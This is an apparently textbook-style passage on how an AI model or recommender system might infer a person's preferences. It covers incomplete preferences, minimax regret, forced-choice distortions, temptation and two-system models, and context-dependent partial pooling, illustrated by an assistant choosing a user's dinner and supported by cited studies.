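The totals change linearly with the weight, so a dish that scores higher than another at both ends of the range scores higher everywhere in between. The stew scores higher than the burger throughout. The salad scores lower than both dishes at 0.4 and higher than both at 0.7, so it is incomparable with either.

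The small-improvement test gives the right result here. If a better dressing raised the salad's pleasure score from 3 to 4, its total at a weight of 0.4 would rise to 6.0, still below the stew's 6.6, so Ana would remain undecided. The dressing would have to add two points of pleasure to make the salad at least as good as the stew at every weight.

This range differs from the belief in the previous section because Ana has no single true weight between 0.4 and 0.7 for the assistant to discover. If the assistant is uncertain where her range begins and ends, it also needs a belief about the range itself. A program can learn a set of utility functions from choices, at least in a simple case. In a demonstration by Benavoli and colleagues, a program observed 100 choices by a simulated person who had two utility functions and could keep several options when none was clearly best. It recovered both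 functions, except for differences of scale that would not have changed the choices.

### Choosing dinner anyway

Comparing the dishes at every weight eliminates the burger but leaves both the salad and the stew. The assistant still has to order one, so it needs a second rule to choose between them.

One such rule is minimax regret. A dish's regret at a given weight is how far its total falls below the highest total on the menu. The assistant finds each dish's largest regret across the range of weights, then orders the dish whose largest regret is smallest. The salad's largest regret is 1.2, at a weight of 0.4, where it scores 5.4 and the stew scores 6.6. The stew's largest regret is 0.9 and the burger's is 3.1, both at a weight of 0.7, so the assistant orders the stew.

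The assistant could instead assign probabilities to the weights and order the dish with the highest average total. If every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is equally likely, the stew averages 6.45, the salad 6.3 and the burger 5.15, so the stew wins again. But if the assistant thinks higher weights are more likely, so that the average weight is 0.6, the salad wins by 6.6 to 6.4. Minimax regret still picks the stew, because it doesn't use probabilities.

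The main argument for minimax regret when a preference is unsettled is that it needs only a range of possible weights, not a probability for each one. If Ana has no weight, it isn't clear what the probability that her weight is 0.6 would mean. The assistant could treat it as the probability that she would settle on 0.6 if she thought about it, but it may have no evidence about that either. Minimax regret also guarantees that, whichever weight in the range she settles on, the stew will be at most 0.9 points worse for her than the best option.

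However, the rule depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the upper end moves from 0.7 to 0.75, the stew's largest regret rises to 1.25 and the rule switches to the salad, even if the assistant considers such a high weight very unlikely. The choice can also change when the menu gains a dish that the assistant doesn't order. Adding steamed vegetables, with 10 for health and 2 for pleasure, raises the stew's largest regret to 1.3. The vegetables' largest regret is 1.4, so the assistant orders the salad.

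Minimax regret can even choose a dish that is never the best. Suppose the restaurant adds grilled fish, which scores 7 for health and 5 for pleasure, to the original three dishes. At every weight in the range, either the salad or the stew beats it. But the fish is never more than 0.8 points behind the best dish, so the rule picks it. Averaging would never do this, because each dish's average total is its total at the average weight, so the dish it picks is the best one at that weight. One fix is to apply minimax regret only to dishes that are best at some weight in the range, which excludes the fish.

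Averaging seems the better rule for choosing dinner, where a mistake matters little and there is another meal tomorrow, if the assistant has some basis for its probabilities. The guarantee is more valuable when a bad choice would have serious consequences and be hard to undo, as with signing a lease.

### What forced answers do to the learner

These methods need evidence about which options a person has no settled preference between, and many systems never collect it. If an app offers Ana the salad and the stew with no way to say "I can't choose", she has to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues analysed what a learner would infer from a forced choice like hers.

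Benavoli and colleagues suppose that a person forced to compare incomparable options combines their utility functions using a weight that varies somewhat from one choice to the next. The person always picks the option that is better under the current weight. But they prove that the person appears to make random errors if a learner assumes a single fixed utility function. The apparent error rate is highest where the options involve a trade-off.

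Suppose Ana's weight on health averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.075, so it falls between 0.4 and 0.7 about 95% of the time. At her average weight, the stew is ahead of the salad by 0.15 points. Their formula implies that she would choose the salad about 39% of the time, so if the app asked her twice, her answers would conflict nearly half the time. If she instead chooses between the stew and another stew that scores 0.15 less on both health and pleasure, the totals again differ by 0.15, but she picks the better stew every time. The Boltzmann model considers only the difference in utility, so it predicts the same error rate for both pairs, and no value of β can fit her behaviour.

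A learner that treats a person as error-prone may stop leaving decisions to them. Benavoli and colleagues show that this happens if the learner is already certain of its estimate of the person's utilities.

The result also applies to how companies train language models. People compare two answers from a model and say which they prefer, usually without a "cannot say" option, and the company trains the model on those preferences. Benavoli and colleagues call this procedure "flawed from the start". Their proof shows that forced answers can distort what a learner infers, but not how often this happens, which depends on how many comparisons people find impossible to make.

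Experiments suggest that forcing people to choose does distort the preferences they express. Nielsen and Rigotti gave the same people the same gambles with and without the option of saying they didn't know. People were inconsistent far more often when they had to choose, preferring A to B and B to C but C to A. The gaps and ties they reported when free to do so explained about a third of these inconsistencies. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) found that incomplete preferences explained behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice for most people who sometimes put off a choice when allowed to.

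How much this matters depends on what the system does with its estimates. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people choosing which of several candidates should receive something scarce, such as a donated kidney. Each person gave fixed weights to five features of the candidates, and a program tried to learn the weights by asking which of two candidates the person preferred. A person was undecided when strong reasons on both sides nearly balanced, or when neither side had strong reasons. The program made them answer anyway, and Flanigan and Si tested three ways they might do so. The table shows how much the resulting errors worsened the choices, as a percentage of the difference between the best and worst available choices.

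| How undecided people answered | Average loss | Loss in the worst single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Went by their most important feature that favoured one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The averages look harmless, but the worst decisions do not, so a designer who checks only average performance could miss the problem.

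Flanigan and Si then let people answer "undecided". With a moderate amount of indecision, the program's average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%. A program that forced answers lost 1.2%, even though its simulated people behaved exactly as it assumed, and one that discarded undecided answers lost 1.8%. Undecided answers help because they are informative. The salad and the stew tie when Ana's weight on health is about 0.57. If she chooses the stew, the assistant learns only that her weight is probably below that. If she says she is torn, it learns that her weight is close to 0.57 or, if she has a range of weights, that the range includes 0.57.

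Asking people whether they were indifferent or torn hardly sped up learning, so one extra button was enough. The distinction still matters for what the assistant does next, since an indifferent Ana won't mind which dish arrives. The extra button does not require the designer to model a person with a set of utility functions. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) adds "indecisive" as a possible response but still gives each person one underlying utility function.

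Flanigan and Si's simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, but real people might press "undecided" to save effort. The program also chose which questions to ask, which probably made that answer more useful than it would be in a fixed questionnaire.

### Answers that people construct when asked

A "cannot say" button also depends on people noticing that they can't say, and many apparently don't. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 95% of participants stated a clear preference in one part and the opposite preference in the other for at least one pair of gambles. Some of these reversals were probably slips, but they were most common for the pairs that other people said they couldn't rank.

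These reversals fit the view, which the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein helped to develop, that people construct many preferences when asked. The form of the question can have a large effect. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes an experiment in which 48% of people who chose directly between two options picked the one that did better on pollution. A second group did a matching task, in which people typically fill in a missing figure so that two options become equally good, and only 12% of their answers favoured that option.

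In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) found that even an irrelevant number can affect how much people say they would pay for something. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Their answers had real consequences, since each student might have to buy one of the products. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The digits are effectively random, so the two groups should have had much the same tastes.

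One class of students is a small sample, and perhaps they didn't know what a keyboard was worth, so the researchers ran further experiments with something that has no market price. They played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second noise and asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Everyone then named the payment they would need to hear the noise for various lengths of time. Those asked about 10 cents wanted about 40 cents on average, and those asked about 50 cents wanted about 60. They had all just heard the noise, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference.

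But the same students had very stable preferences between products. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Other evidence suggests that many everyday preferences are settled. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which 138 people chose from 50 menus of consumer goods and could pick more than one item from each. Most behaved much as textbook utility theory predicts, with a few ties. Nielsen and Rigotti think that forced choices capture people's tastes fairly well when the options are simple.

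A set of utility functions can account for both the stability and the arbitrariness. Every function in the set ranks the better wine above the ordinary one, so no anchor reverses that preference. The functions assign different dollar values to a bottle, which leaves room for a random number to influence the answer. For an assistant, then, a person's rankings of similar things are more trustworthy than their trade-offs between different things, such as health and pleasure. But averaging over hypotheses requires those trade-offs.

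Consistent choices are weaker evidence of settled preferences than they seem. Ariely and colleagues think that people treat their first answer as a precedent. A student who has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary wine will then price the better one above $25, and the prices will look as though they came from settled values. If Ana once picked the stew over the salad almost at random and has ordered it out of habit ever since, her hundredth order is weak evidence of what she preferred before the first, though by then she may have come to prefer the stew.

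## Separating lasting preferences from passing ones

Temptation, like habit, can make a long record of orders poor evidence of what Ana values. Suppose she means to eat well but gives in to a burger on most evenings. An assistant that counts orders will infer that she puts taste first. Each craving passes after the meal, but cravings return so often that they dominate the record.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest hopes the host will move it. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, a refill might be welcome. The host can't tell from the amount eaten whether the guest would welcome a refill.

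### Longer sessions that are worth less

Kleinberg and colleagues model this conflict in someone scrolling through a feed. The person has an impulsive system 1, which reacts only to the current item, and a forward-looking system 2, which weighs the whole session. The names come from psychology, but the model doesn't depend on any particular theory of the mind.

Suppose Ana watches short cooking videos while she waits for dinner. Four numbers describe her session:

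- v is the average value of a video to system 2 while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she would do with the time.
- q is the probability, after each video, that system 2 wants another.
- p is the probability that a video appeals to system 1. When it does, she starts the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content.

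The session has two phases. While system 2 is still interested, each video gives Ana a net value of v − W, and this phase lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) videos on average. Once system 2 has had enough, she can leave only when a video fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p ÷ (1 − p) videos on average, and each one costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and gives up her time. Adding the phases together gives:

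Expected length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

Expected net value = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If it expects the net value to be negative, Ana doesn't open it, and the length and value of her session are both zero.

Let W = 1, v = 1.2 and q = 0.9. The first phase lasts 10 videos and is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2. The table shows what happens as the videos become more moreish.

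| p | Videos watched | Net value to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.667 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.8, if she foresees the session | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8, if she opens the app anyway | 14 | −2 |

A platform that maximises session length will raise p to two thirds, where Ana gains nothing from her visits. If it raises p any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly go "cold turkey". The last row falls outside their model because, in that case, Ana misjudges what the session will be like.

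The platform can't detect the problem from session length. If p stays at 0.5 and better videos raise q from 0.9 to about 0.909, sessions again last 12 videos, but each is now worth 1.2 to Ana instead of nothing.

Tempting content isn't always bad for Ana, because videos that appeal to system 1 may also be more enjoyable for system 2. If v increases with p as v = 1.2 + 0.4p, the net value of a session rises from 2 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.84. Ana would be worse off with a filter that removed everything tempting than with a moderate amount of tempting content.

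Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy. The harm comes from reading behaviour as preference, so better incentives alone would not prevent it. They point out that a browser plug-in written only to help the user would make the same mistake if it reordered a feed by past activity. A personal assistant that learned only from Ana's orders would also make this mistake.

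### Choices made in advance

Another explanation of temptation is that people give extra weight to whatever comes soonest. Under hyperbolic discounting, a person multiplies the value of an outcome d days away by 1 ÷ (1 + kd), where k measures impatience. This factor falls quickly over the first few days and slowly after that. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When day 30 arrives, that person switches and takes the $100.

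The same thing can happen at dinner. Suppose Ana puts health first, so the salad is worth 2 to her in total and the burger 1. All of the salad's value comes the next day, when she feels well. The burger is worth 1.5 at dinner and −0.5 the next day. If k = 1 and she chooses at the table, the salad counts for 2 ÷ 2 = 1 and the burger for 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25, so she orders the burger. If she chooses the day before, her values are the same, but the salad counts for 0.67 and the burger for 0.58, so she orders the salad.

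An order placed in advance is therefore useful evidence about what Ana wants over the long run. People do seem to choose differently in advance. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) cites a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, in which customers watched films in a different order from their rental queues. But an early choice can also be badly informed. On Monday Ana doesn't know how hungry she will be on Tuesday, or what mood she will be in. A switch from salad to burger suggests temptation only if she learned nothing relevant in between.

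People who foresee their own weakness provide a different kind of evidence when they pay to guard against it. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) mentions people who hire a personal trainer to force them out of bed at 6am, an arrangement economists call a commitment device. Someone who expected to follow through on their plans would have no reason to use one, so if Ana asks the assistant to lock in Thursday's salad, she reveals both her goal and her doubt that she will keep to it. But people who don't foresee temptation won't guard against it, so an assistant can't conclude from the absence of commitment devices that a person has no conflict between their goals and their impulses.

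### Inferring temptation and false beliefs together

Evans and colleagues turn these ideas into a method of inference. Their program models many possible people, each with a particular set of values, beliefs about the world, degree of impatience and tendency to make random errors. It calculates how probable the observed behaviour would be for each person, then uses Bayes' rule to infer all of these traits at once. An ordinary choice model attributes every departure from the best option to random error.

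Their example is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. If she preferred donuts, she would have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started, and if she preferred the cafe, she would have kept walking. Her route makes sense if she prefers the cafe overall but did not expect the donuts to tempt her once she was near them. Beth has similar preferences but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donuts.

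In the most important test, the program was given three trips by one person, two to a donut shop and one to the cafe by Beth's longer route. A program that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that this person preferred donuts. The full program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, because the detour is hard to explain if they preferred donuts.

Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them thought the person preferred the cafe. With so few people, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split, so the result only weakly supports their claim that people agreed with the program. It is better evidence against simple counting, since most people who counted trips would have picked the donuts.

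Two other experiments suggest that people are more likely to infer temptation when they have seen earlier choices. In one, 120 people who had already seen someone go to the cafe twice rated temptation as the best explanation of trips like Alice's and Beth's. In the other, 71 people saw a trip without any history and wrote their own explanations. They suggested a plain preference or a mistaken belief more often than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, and Beth might have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation. An assistant can therefore rarely diagnose a lapse from one odd order, and it helps to record what Ana knew when she ordered.

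A program and onlookers can agree and both be wrong, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher knows the true values. Peysakhovich simulated a dieter on a grid with a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 valued the donut at 1 and the smoothie at 0, while system 2 valued the smoothie at 1 and the donut at −1. System 2 could overrule system 1, but with a penalty proportional to what system 1 would lose.

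Standard inverse reinforcement learning concluded that the dieter liked donuts, because a dieter who started close to one ate it. A helper that relied on this result would offer more donuts. A version with the correct two-system model inferred that only system 1 liked them. Peysakhovich then tested versions that were wrong about whether system 1 anticipates system 2's restraint. Wrongly assuming that it doesn't led to the same mistake as the standard method, but the opposite error did not. The program also had the true discount rates and a large amount of data, which an assistant would not have.

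### Return visits and later ratings

Instead of modelling each lapse, a system could watch whether people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that an impulsive session makes a return visit more likely for a short time, while a valuable one does so for longer. In their model, the rate of visits at any moment is a constant plus a contribution from every past visit. After a time s, each past visit contributes:

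a₁r₁ × exp(−r₁s) + a₂r₂ × exp(−r₂s)

Here a₁ measures the session's impulsive appeal, which decays at rate r₁, and a₂ measures its lasting value, which decays at the slower rate r₂. In most of the simulations r₁ was 4 and r₂ was 1, so one unit of time after a visit, the impulsive part had fallen to 2% of its starting strength and the lasting part to 37%. A return long after the last visit is therefore evidence of lasting value.

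Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, impulse can be separated from lasting value given enough data. In their simulations, the method recovered a user's two sets of tastes well when their decay rates were far apart, but failed when the rates were equal, because impulse and value then have indistinguishable effects on the data. When the two sets of tastes conflicted even slightly, recommendations based on engagement gave the simulated user roughly half the value of recommendations based on estimated lasting value.

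These tests used data generated by the model itself, so they show that the calculation works if people behave as assumed. The experiment on decay rates used more than a million visits by a single simulated user, which would take about 280 years at ten visits a day. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from similar users, but the less alike the users are, the more the method learns about an average person instead of Ana. The proof also requires that what the user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before, and a feed that adapts after each visit would break this condition.

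A more basic worry is that people return to things that do them no good. The model allows for repeated impulsive visits but leaves out long-term addiction, in which someone may keep coming back whatever the visits are like. If Ana goes back to the burger bar every week out of a compulsion she hates, a system that treats late returns as a sign of value will send her there more often.

Ratings are another source of evidence, because people usually give them after the temptation has passed. Anwar and colleagues give every option two scores, one for enrichment (what the person would gain from it) and one for temptation. In their model, people choose the option with the highest weighted average of the two. Ratings also reflect both, but they assume that people weight enrichment more heavily when rating than when choosing. Something that people often choose but rate poorly is therefore probably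 tempting but not enriching. This fits research that *Bonsai* (2025) reviews, in which social media users later reported not wanting to see the uncivil or emotionally charged posts in their feeds.

Even when a system has estimated both scores, recommending whatever is most enriching can fail, because a recommendation helps only if the person takes it, and there is always something else to do. Anwar and colleagues describe how one of them ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. Suppose Ana gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 when she chooses, which is typical of their simulated users, and has a frozen pizza at home.

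| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chicken wrap | 1.5 | 2 | 1.875 |
| Burger | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Frozen pizza at home | 0.5 | 2 | 1.625 |

If the assistant suggests only the salad, Ana eats the pizza. If it suggests the wrap, she eats the wrap and is better off, though the salad would have been even better for her. Adding the burger makes her worse off, because she will choose it over the wrap. In a standard choice model, an extra option can't make the chooser worse off. When the alternative to using the system is better than anything it can offer, as for a student who should be studying, the best recommendation is a dull one or none.

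In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this strategy gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, by ratings, by temptation or by enrichment alone. It also beat recommendations based on clicks and on ratings in a simulation built from real film ratings on the website MovieLens. But Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the clicks, and they assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings. In both tests, the simulated users chose exactly as the theory predicts, but real viewers might not.

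### Feeds that follow stated goals

The most direct evidence of people's long-run goals is what they say those goals are. Stated goals can differ greatly from what a feed infers from clicks. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that when young adults arranged a news feed themselves, their order resembled the engagement-maximising feed even less than a random order did.

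Two recent systems let people steer recommendations in ordinary language. *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025) adds to a recommender's usual score a term for how well each item fits the user's written request. In a test, 19 users of the film site Letterboxd spent eight minutes with this system and eight with ordinary filters for genre and decade. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 with written requests and 4.4 with the filters, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with written requests and 14% with the filters, but the difference was not significant.

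Eight minutes is too short to show whether people keep to their goals. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) ran a ten-day field study in which 15 people used YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Everyone could write down what they wanted to see more of or avoid. The system, also called Compass, prompted one group as they scrolled. For example, if someone watched several gaming clips and then disliked one, it might suggest adding "video games" to the list of things to avoid. For this group, Compass also regularly simulated viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's algorithm and added or removed videos directly, while the other group had to start this process themselves.

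| | With prompts and automatic steering | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to stated preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

People without prompts tended to forget about the system or lose track of their preferences, and on average they started steering less than twice. So a settings page where Ana can write "help me eat well" probably won't do much unless the assistant acts on what she writes and sometimes brings it up again. The two groups rated their systems about equally easy to use, so the prompts don't seem to have been a burden. But the study had only 15 people, and because all of them could state preferences, it mainly tests prompting and automatic steering. It doesn't show whether people were better off after watching what they had asked for.

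Asking people to reflect may also change the standard they judge by. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people approved of 56% of the posts in feeds built from an interview about what they wanted, compared with 50% in a baseline feed. But people who had done the interview rated every feed lower, including the baseline. The interview may have helped them notice what they had wanted all along, or it may have given them a stricter standard.

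### Which self counts

All the two-system models give priority to the reflective self's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the "actual" ones, and Peysakhovich acknowledges that judging whether a person is better off depends on a similar assumption. No amount of behavioural data can confirm this assumption. Ana's choices may show that she plans salads and eats burgers, but someone still has to decide whether her plans or her eating matters more.

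An assistant that leaves the burger off Ana's list because she would choose it could be called paternalistic, since it restricts her choices for her own good. Anwar and colleagues reply that their system adds no moral standards beyond the user's own desires. They also argue that no alternative is neutral, because a system that follows clicks favors the impulsive self. They suggest letting users choose at the start between this system and one based on engagement, and predict that users would always choose the first, because it serves the goals of the self that is choosing.

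The prediction may well be right, but it weakens the argument. If Ana makes the choice only when she is being reflective, the fact that her reflective preference wins is little evidence that it should. She might decide differently at eight o'clock on a Friday evening. The assistant's behaviour is easier to defend if she can see and reverse what it does. If she set the goal, knows that the assistant has left out the burger and can still order one easily, the assistant is helping her carry out her own plan. She has no way to correct a mistake if the assistant decides she is weak-willed and edits the menu without telling her.

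Plans can also be mistaken. The person who ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* and never watched it may have given in to temptation, or may have liked the idea of watching a long classic more than they would have liked watching it. A spontaneous choice can take account of things the plan left out, such as how tired someone is, and some pleasures depend on being unplanned. One Letterboxd user in Carroll and colleagues' study deliberately kept her requests vague, explaining, "I don't want to just be given exactly what I want." Kleinberg and colleagues agree that a thoughtful host would still serve some chips.

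People usually report regret in a reflective mood, so using it to decide between the two selves tends to favour the plan. An assistant can add to this bias by asking Ana about regret only after she eats burgers, because it will then never learn that she regrets some of the salads.

Another approach is to ask what Ana wants to want. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such desires about desires "second-order", and contrasted a drug addict who hates his craving with one who is glad of it. They behave alike, but only the first would welcome help to stop. On this view, a want doesn't count for less just because it is sudden. The assistant should respect Ana's Friday craving for a burger if she likes having it, and give it less weight if she wishes it would go away.

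Second-order preferences also help with a case that the two-system models can get badly wrong. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may still plan tiny meals days ahead and delete food apps to avoid temptation. Under those models, the advance choices and the commitment device would both count as evidence that eating very little is this person's real goal. Yet the person may want to be free of those plans and may see a sudden appetite as a sign of recovery.

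A utility function that only scores dishes can't represent a person's wish about the scores themselves. An assistant could store such wishes separately, but it would still need a reason to give them priority. Ana might have a third-order preference about her second-order one, and so on. One reply is that the series can stop wherever she no longer feels conflict. A similar conflict arises between a person's earlier and later preferences when the assistant itself has changed what they want.

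The answers can also depend on how the assistant asks. A religious believer might say no to "Do you want to doubt your faith?" and yes to "Do you want to know the truth?", even if learning the truth would lead to doubt. Similarly, Ana might say she wants to stop craving burgers and also wants to stop worrying about what she eats. If her answers conflict, her second-order preferences may be as unsettled as her choice between the salad and the stew, and the assistant should not decide for her which answer to follow.

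## Accounting for context and company

Ana may want burgers when she eats with friends and salads the rest of the week, and see no conflict between the two. In that case, her Friday burger isn't a sign of temptation or unsettled values. To serve her well, an assistant has to learn the scope of each preference, meaning the situations in which it should guide the assistant's behaviour.

### Four ways a situation can matter

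Eating with friends can change how much Ana values a dish. She may enjoy a burger more with them in a noisy bar than at her desk. If so, her order at the bar is good evidence about her values, but mainly for similar evenings.

The situation can also change whom the user is choosing for. If Ana orders a burger for a friend who is running late, the assistant learns what she thinks the friend likes, but almost nothing about what she wants for herself.

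Third, the situation may limit Ana's options. If the kitchen has run out of salad and Ana knows it, she will order the burger whether she puts health or taste first. Both hypotheses give the burger a probability of 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the assistant's belief at 80%. Shortages of time and money can limit her options in the same way. The choice model should compare the burger only with dishes Ana could have had.

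Finally, the people Ana is with can change what she is willing to choose or say. She may want the salad but order the burger because she doesn't want her friends to think she is dieting. If she also values fitting in, the burger may be worth more to her that evening, but only because her friends see her order it. That extra value disappears when she eats alone.

A designer can build all four effects into the choice model by making the probability of a choice depend on the situation as well as on the person's preferences. In *Where and What*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) do something like this for a shopping assistant. For each item the customer can see, a language model estimates how likely the customer's remarks would be if they wanted the item and if they didn't. Someone who asks "Any other options?" probably doesn't want the jeans on offer. On one of the two test sets, the assistant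 ranked the right item first 39% of the time with this step and 32% without it.

### Ordering in front of friends

People do order differently when others are listening. Ariely and Levav (2000), in *Sequential Choice in Group Settings*, collected the lunch orders of 2,202 people at 814 tables in a Chinese restaurant in North Carolina. The restaurant offered 25 lunches and served them as individual portions. For each table, the researchers calculated a variety score:

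Variety = (number of different dishes − 1) ÷ (number of diners − 1)

The variety score is 0 if everyone at a table orders the same dish and 1 if everyone orders a different one. To estimate the variety expected by chance, a computer shuffled the diners into imaginary tables of the same sizes 100 times. The real tables averaged 0.952 and the shuffled ones 0.925, and none of the 100 shuffles produced as much variety as the real tables. The menu had so many dishes that even randomly grouped diners rarely ordered the same one, which left little room for a larger difference. At tables of four, the real average was 0.968 and the shuffled average was 0.892, while at tables of three the two were nearly the same.

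Lunch orders can't show whether anyone gave up a dish they wanted, so Ariely and Levav ran an experiment at a brewery. Posing as waiters, they offered free samples of four beers to 100 tables. People at half of the tables ordered aloud, one after another, while those at the other half each marked a choice on a private menu.

| | Ordered aloud | Ordered privately |
|---|---|---|
| Average variety score | 0.84 | 0.46 |
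| Average liking for the beer, from 0 to 10 | 6.8 | 7.75 |
| Wished they had ordered a different beer | 38% | 12% |

The first person to order aloud had no earlier orders to differ from, and liked their beer about as much as people who ordered privately. Those who ordered later liked theirs less, and 48% of them wished they had chosen another, compared with 24% of those who went first. The researchers chose at random whom to ask first, so keen beer drinkers couldn't volunteer to order first.

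A third study, with 45 groups of business students choosing wine, suggests why people do this. Groups whose members scored higher on a questionnaire about the need to be unique chose more varied wines. Groups that hadn't tasted the wines also chose somewhat more variety, perhaps to learn from each other's reactions, but that difference could have been due to chance.

Company can also make people's choices more alike. Ariely and Levav think people rarely order only a small salad when everyone else is having a main course, or choose something at a very different price. *Revisiting individual choices in group settings* (Quester and Steyer, 2010) examines how the group's opinion, and whether it is unanimous, can explain what each person orders. An assistant therefore can't apply a fixed correction for the presence of friends.

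The assistant can still interpret a public order more cautiously. Suppose a friend has just ordered the salad, and copying a friend's order lowers Ana's utility by 1 point. With β = 1, a health-first Ana orders the burger half the time and a taste-first Ana 88% of the time. Her ordering a burger then lowers the probability that she is health-first from 80% to 69%, instead of to 60% if she were choosing alone. Lowering β would be a poor substitute, because the direction in which she departs from her own preferences depends on what her friends ordered. If the assistant wants to know what she enjoys, it learns more from an order she placed first or in private, or from a rating she gives later.

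### Sharing evidence between contexts

Suppose Ana rates her meals privately the next day. She gives rich food an average of 3 out of 10 overall, but 8 at dinners with friends. An assistant with one profile for all situations would use the 3 everywhere. That estimate is stable because it draws on every meal, but for dinners with friends it is five points too low on average.

If the assistant kept a separate profile for each context, it would use the 8 at dinners with friends. However, it would have no information about a new context, and after one dinner its estimate would depend entirely on that dinner, even if it was an unusually good birthday party.

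Statisticians call the compromise partial pooling. Each context has its own deviation from a shared baseline, and the assistant trusts the deviation more as evidence accumulates:

Estimate = baseline + n ÷ (n + k) × (average in this context − baseline)

Here n is the number of observations in the context and k controls how cautious the assistant is. With k = 4, two dinners with friends give 3 + (2 ÷ 6) × 5 = 4.7, and twelve give 3 + (12 ÷ 16) × 5 = 6.75. The table assumes that her average with friends stays at 8.

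| Dinners with friends | One profile | Separate profiles | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | No estimate | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 6.75 |
| 36 | 3 | 8 | 7.5 |

Setting k to 4 has the same effect as adding four imaginary dinners with friends at which Ana rated rich food 3. In the standard version of the method, which assumes bell curves, k is the variance of her ratings within a context divided by the variance of the context averages around the baseline. A value of 4 therefore suits someone whose ratings within a context have twice the standard deviation of those averages. If company affects Ana's ratings more than this, k should be smaller. With k = 1, two real dinners would raise the estimate to 6.3. The assistant can estimate k once it has seen her in several contexts, and until then it could use a value that works for most people.

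Partial pooling suits gradual learning from noisy ratings, but it is too slow when a user states a preference outright. If Ana says that she always wants something rich when she is out with friends, the assistant should be able to act on that without first collecting ratings from twelve dinners.

*Preference-Driven Online Adaptation for Personalized Interaction Initiation in Proactive AI Assistants* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula, with k = 2.5, to an assistant that decides when to speak up uninvited. Every two and a half minutes, the assistant checks what the user is doing, and it learns from feedback whether that was a good moment to speak. The researchers tested several versions on 32 simulated users over 14 days, using a score from 0 to 100 that rewards speaking at the right moments and penalises needless interruptions.

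A version that used only each user's overall rate of welcoming interruptions scored 1. The score rose to 18 with separate counts for each half-hour of the day and each stage of the current activity. It reached 26 when the assistant pulled those counts towards the user's overall rate and gave more weight to contexts with more data. These two changes were made together, so the last gain doesn't show how much pooling contributed. Also, a language model classed only about 1% of moments as right for interrupting. That made a single overall rate nearly useless, whereas it would be a sensible first guess for Ana's dinners.

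### Choosing the contexts

Partial pooling requires a list of contexts. A designer can fix the list in advance, as with the half-hour slots, but Wang and colleagues also let their assistant build one as it goes. The assistant compares a description of the user's current activity with those it has stored, and adds a new entry if none is close enough. To make a decision, it uses evidence from up to twelve stored activities, giving the most similar ones the most weight. Feedback received while someone was cooking pasta can then help when they are cooking rice. This raised the score from 26 to 29.

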